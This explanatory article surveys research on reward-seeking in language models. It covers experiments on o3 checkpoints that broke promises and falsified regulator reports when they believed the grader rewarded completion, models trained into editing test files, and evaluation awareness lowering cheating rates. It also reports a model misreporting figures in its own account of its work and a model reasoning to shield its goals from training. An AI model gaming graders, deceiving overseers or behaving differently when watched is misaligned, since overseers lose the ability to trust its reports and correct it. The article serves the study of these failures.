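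To check the method, the researchers trained three models: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure identified the right party in nearly every comparison, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training. They note that the model they started from already favored the grader, and that training had still moved it toward users.

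### How the o3 checkpoints changed

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. These came from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve o3's capabilities and included no safety training. The four parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional European law. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to test every pair of parties on three points of style, in both directions. Each copy worked through 14 sets of coding tasks.

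In the three pairs that included the grader, the average gap in its favor grew from the early checkpoint to the late one. In the three control pairs without the grader, such as users against leadership, the gap stayed flat or changed comparatively little. The growth therefore doesn't just reflect later checkpoints becoming more responsive to what the documents said about any party.

The control is imperfect because two parties with equal influence would cancel out however well a model had absorbed the documents, so better absorption could in principle widen only the gaps with the grader. The researchers examined this and several other possible causes and found that none adequately explained the change. The trend was strong on short Python problems and on a task about keeping promises, but weaker and sometimes uncertain on programming exercises and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

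The first experiment dealt with quotation marks, which are harmless, so the researchers repeated it with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

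| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. A second task, where the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern. In one transcript from the promise task, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treats any deception as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs tests on the code, and it made the promise and used the tool anyway.

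The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often after learning that the grader rewards completion as it had before reading any documents, perhaps because it already assumed something like this. Nearly all of the difference between the two copies came from the other one, which became much more honest once it believed that honesty would be rewarded.

Training with a flawed grader may make models more inclined to please graders. Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues measured how far these models and the original versions shifted toward the grader's preference on one point of style. The average shift was 33 percentage points in OpenAI's original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned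 editing tests, so the training seems to have taught the models something broader than how to edit them.

The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model family, and it doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Most of the tasks were short. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably, so if it found nothing in another model, that could be because the method had failed. A future model might also notice that its beliefs were planted and hide its reaction.

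### Why varied training may not remove it

The usual way to fix a shortcut is to add cases in which it fails, such as X-rays from hospitals with equal rates of pneumonia. This is unlikely to work on a policy that predicts its grader well, because the policy will also predict what the grader will reward in the new cases.

Variety might even help reward-seeking to spread. Suppose that training consists of 10,000 attempts, split evenly between kinds of task. A skill useful for only one kind of task is practiced in 1,000 attempts if there are 10 kinds, but in only 10 attempts if there are 1,000 kinds. The habit of working out what the grader rewards is useful for every task, so if it carries over fully from one task to the next, it benefits from all 10,000 attempts in both cases.

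*Physics of RL* sets out a toy model of this process in a post that divides a policy's attempts into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that don't. Both kinds improve with practice, and training makes the more successful kind more common. In simulations, reward-seeking took over once the training was varied enough, and it required more variety when it started out rarer. The post offers this as a hypothesis and suggests testing it on simple language models in which researchers could measure or set how well each skill carries over.

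The toy model assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and that this reasoning carries over between tasks at least as well as more specific skills do. It also assumes that practice at one of the two kinds of attempt never helps with the other, which the post calls unrealistic. One commenter objected that the model leaves out the effort that reward-seeking takes. A policy that works out what the grader rewards still has to do the task, so it might do better to put all its effort into the task.

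Another objection is that reward-seeking is not the only thing useful across many tasks. Arithmetic is too, and sincerely trying to do what the user asked is just as general as reward-seeking. A variety of tasks alone therefore gives no reason to expect reward-seeking instead of sincere effort. Reward-seeking would have to score higher, and it is most likely to do so where the grader rewards something other than what the user wanted. The quality of the grader may therefore matter a good deal to whether reward-seeking develops at all.

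### One added sentence

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post by peralice (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports a quicker test of a newer model. The task was a honeypot, meaning it offered an obvious opportunity to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The same sentence made little difference with the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it.

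In the post, peralice calls the work "very tentative" because it took only a couple of days. Testing was expensive, so peralice tried only one change to the prompt, the one that had seemed most informative in earlier work. The original title described the model as paranoid, but peralice changed the title after a reader raised doubts in a comment.

Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it expected someone to score its behavior. But the sentence also implies that behavior matters in this task, and a model sincerely trying to do what was asked could reasonably become more careful after reading it. Højmark and colleagues set the grader against another party because of this same ambiguity, which a single sentence in a prompt can't resolve.

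Other results in the post suggest that Fable 5.2's good behavior depends on the setting. On an unfinished benchmark of similar tasks, it cheated in about 10% of attempts, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But Fable 5.2 exploited real flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. Peralice's impression is that it lies and takes advantage of weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

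The post also describes how the model's explanation nearly led a careful reader to overrule the automated grader. When the grader marked some of Fable 5.2's attempts as cheating, peralice skimmed them and at first suspected the grader was wrong, because the model's account of its work seemed honest. But the grader was right. The code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported, and the difference was large enough to matter.

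Anthropic's own audits also found that awareness of being tested influences its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% of those for Opus 5.5 contained internal evidence that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Without such an estimate, an overseer can't tell how much to discount a good result.

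### Wanting the grade and wanting the work

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that if developers build an agent to maximize a grader's verdict, the agent will look for inputs that fool the grader, so improving the grader doesn't address the underlying problem. For example, suppose a hospital asks an agent to shorten its waiting times. One plan would shorten them by a tenth, and the grader gives it 8 out of 10. Another would reclassify waiting patients as "under assessment," which lowers the reported waiting times, and the grader mistakenly gives it 10. An agent built to shorten waits will reject the second plan once it recognizes the deception, but an agent built to get a high grade will choose that plan, because recognizing the deception only confirms that the plan will get the higher grade.

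The two agents may be equally intelligent and face the same grader, but one has a reason to avoid the grader's errors while the other has a reason to look for them. The second agent gets better at finding errors as it becomes more capable, so developers have to keep improving the grader to stay ahead of it. Turner thinks they should instead try to produce an agent that cares about the outcome and so doesn't want to fool anyone.

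An agent that considers only a few plans is unlikely to come across a rare one that fools its grader if it chooses plans at random. This protection is much weaker if the agent understands its grader, because it can then go straight to the kind of plan that would fool it. One reply is that developers can keep correcting their graders, and that real agents search too little to be likely to find a rare error, but this depends on agents not looking for such errors.

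The other reply is that instilling values runs into similar problems. Developers can't write a concern for patients directly into a network. They have to train it, usually with rewards from a grader, and where the grader is wrong, those rewards reinforce the wrong concern. An agent that did care about waiting times would also have to estimate them, and a wide enough search could find a plan that it wrongly estimated would shorten them. A defender of Turner's position can answer that such an agent would at least want to discover its mistake. That is a good answer about an agent that already has the right values, but it doesn't explain how to produce one.

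Training a model with a grader does not necessarily make it want a good grade. Højmark and colleagues cite Turner for the point that a model can learn to act in ways that earn high reward without ever representing reward. Turner's argument about agents that want good grades applies to trained models only to the extent that training makes them seek reward, and the o3 results are evidence that training can do this.

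### What a better grader takes away

Whether a better grader would help depends partly on how much a policy gains by aiming for reward. Take two equally skilled policies, one that tries to do what its users want and one that tries to please the grader. The difference in their average reward is

$$R_{\text{please}} - R_{\text{serve}} = d\,g - m\,\ell$$

Here d is the share of tasks on which the grader rewards something other than what users want, and g is the extra reward the pleasing policy earns on each of those tasks. The pleasing policy misjudges what the grader rewards on a share m of tasks, and loses ℓ in reward each time. If g and ℓ are both 1, d is 5% and m is 1%, the pleasing policy earns an extra 0.04 per task, and training will favor it. If a better grader cuts d to 1%, the advantage disappears. With a perfect grader, the pleasing policy does slightly worse.

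A better grader does reduce the incentive, and in training this could matter a great deal. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task in which Fable 5.2 knew that a published answer was wrong but suspected that the answer key would still reward it. The model reasoned, correctly, that training would penalize an honest answer compared with the published one. A corrected key would have removed this conflict between honesty and reward. Judging by the models that learned to edit their tests, leaving many such conflicts in place can make a model much more attentive to its grader.

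But under a perfect grader, a reward-seeking policy loses reward only through its own misjudgments, which should become rarer as models improve. When d and m are both zero, the two policies earn the same reward on every task, so training doesn't favor either one. A policy that became reward-seeking under an earlier, worse grader could stay that way.

Training against the bad behavior might not help either. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a reward-seeking model might keep seeking reward and learn only that the grader now punishes a certain act in a certain setting. They cite preliminary support from an earlier study of training against deceptive behavior, in which the training generalized less well to new situations when the model had been more aware of its graders.

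A better grader also makes the two policies harder to tell apart. If pleasing and serving call for different answers on 5% of tasks, an overseer who examines 59 random tasks has a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case. If they differ on 0.1% of tasks, the overseer needs to examine about 3,000 for the same chance. The overseer would also have to recognize the case, which is hardest where the grader is wrong. Planting beliefs in the model avoids this problem by creating a disagreement that the ordinary tasks don't contain, but it relies on the model accepting those beliefs.

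For many purposes, developers don't need to worry about this. If a program can check a proof completely, it makes no difference whether the model wanted to prove the theorem or to satisfy the checker. The late o3 checkpoint was honest 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so a grader that reliably rewarded honesty might get honest behavior even from a reward-seeker. But the model would have to believe that the grader was present and could detect a lie. A grader that ran tests on the finished code, for instance, would not detect that the model had broken a promise to write it.

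When no grader sees or can judge its work, a reward-seeking model has no grade to aim for, and its record under good graders is weak evidence of what it will do. That depends largely on why it wanted approval. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as a model that wants a high reward in its current task, but holds that several similar motives are at least as plausible and carry different risks. For example, a model might please its grader to stop its developers from changing some other goal, and even a perfect grader would give it no reason to abandon that goal.

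Such a model would have to think about how training changes it, and at least one model now does so unprompted. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 sometimes reasons that if it misbehaves now, training could make it more likely to misbehave later. The model appeared to be protecting the goals its developers intended. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that this reasoning grew out of reward-seeking during training, and they warn that a model could also use it to preserve bad goals.

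If developers can't make their graders good enough to prevent reward-seeking, they might try to choose which form it takes. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes training models so that any reward hacking they learn is most likely to develop into a harmless kind of reward-seeking rather than something like a long-term desire for power. Graders would still make mistakes that models learn to exploit. Developers would also have to tell the harmless motive from the dangerous one to know whether the training had worked, and the two could produce the same answers under a good grader.
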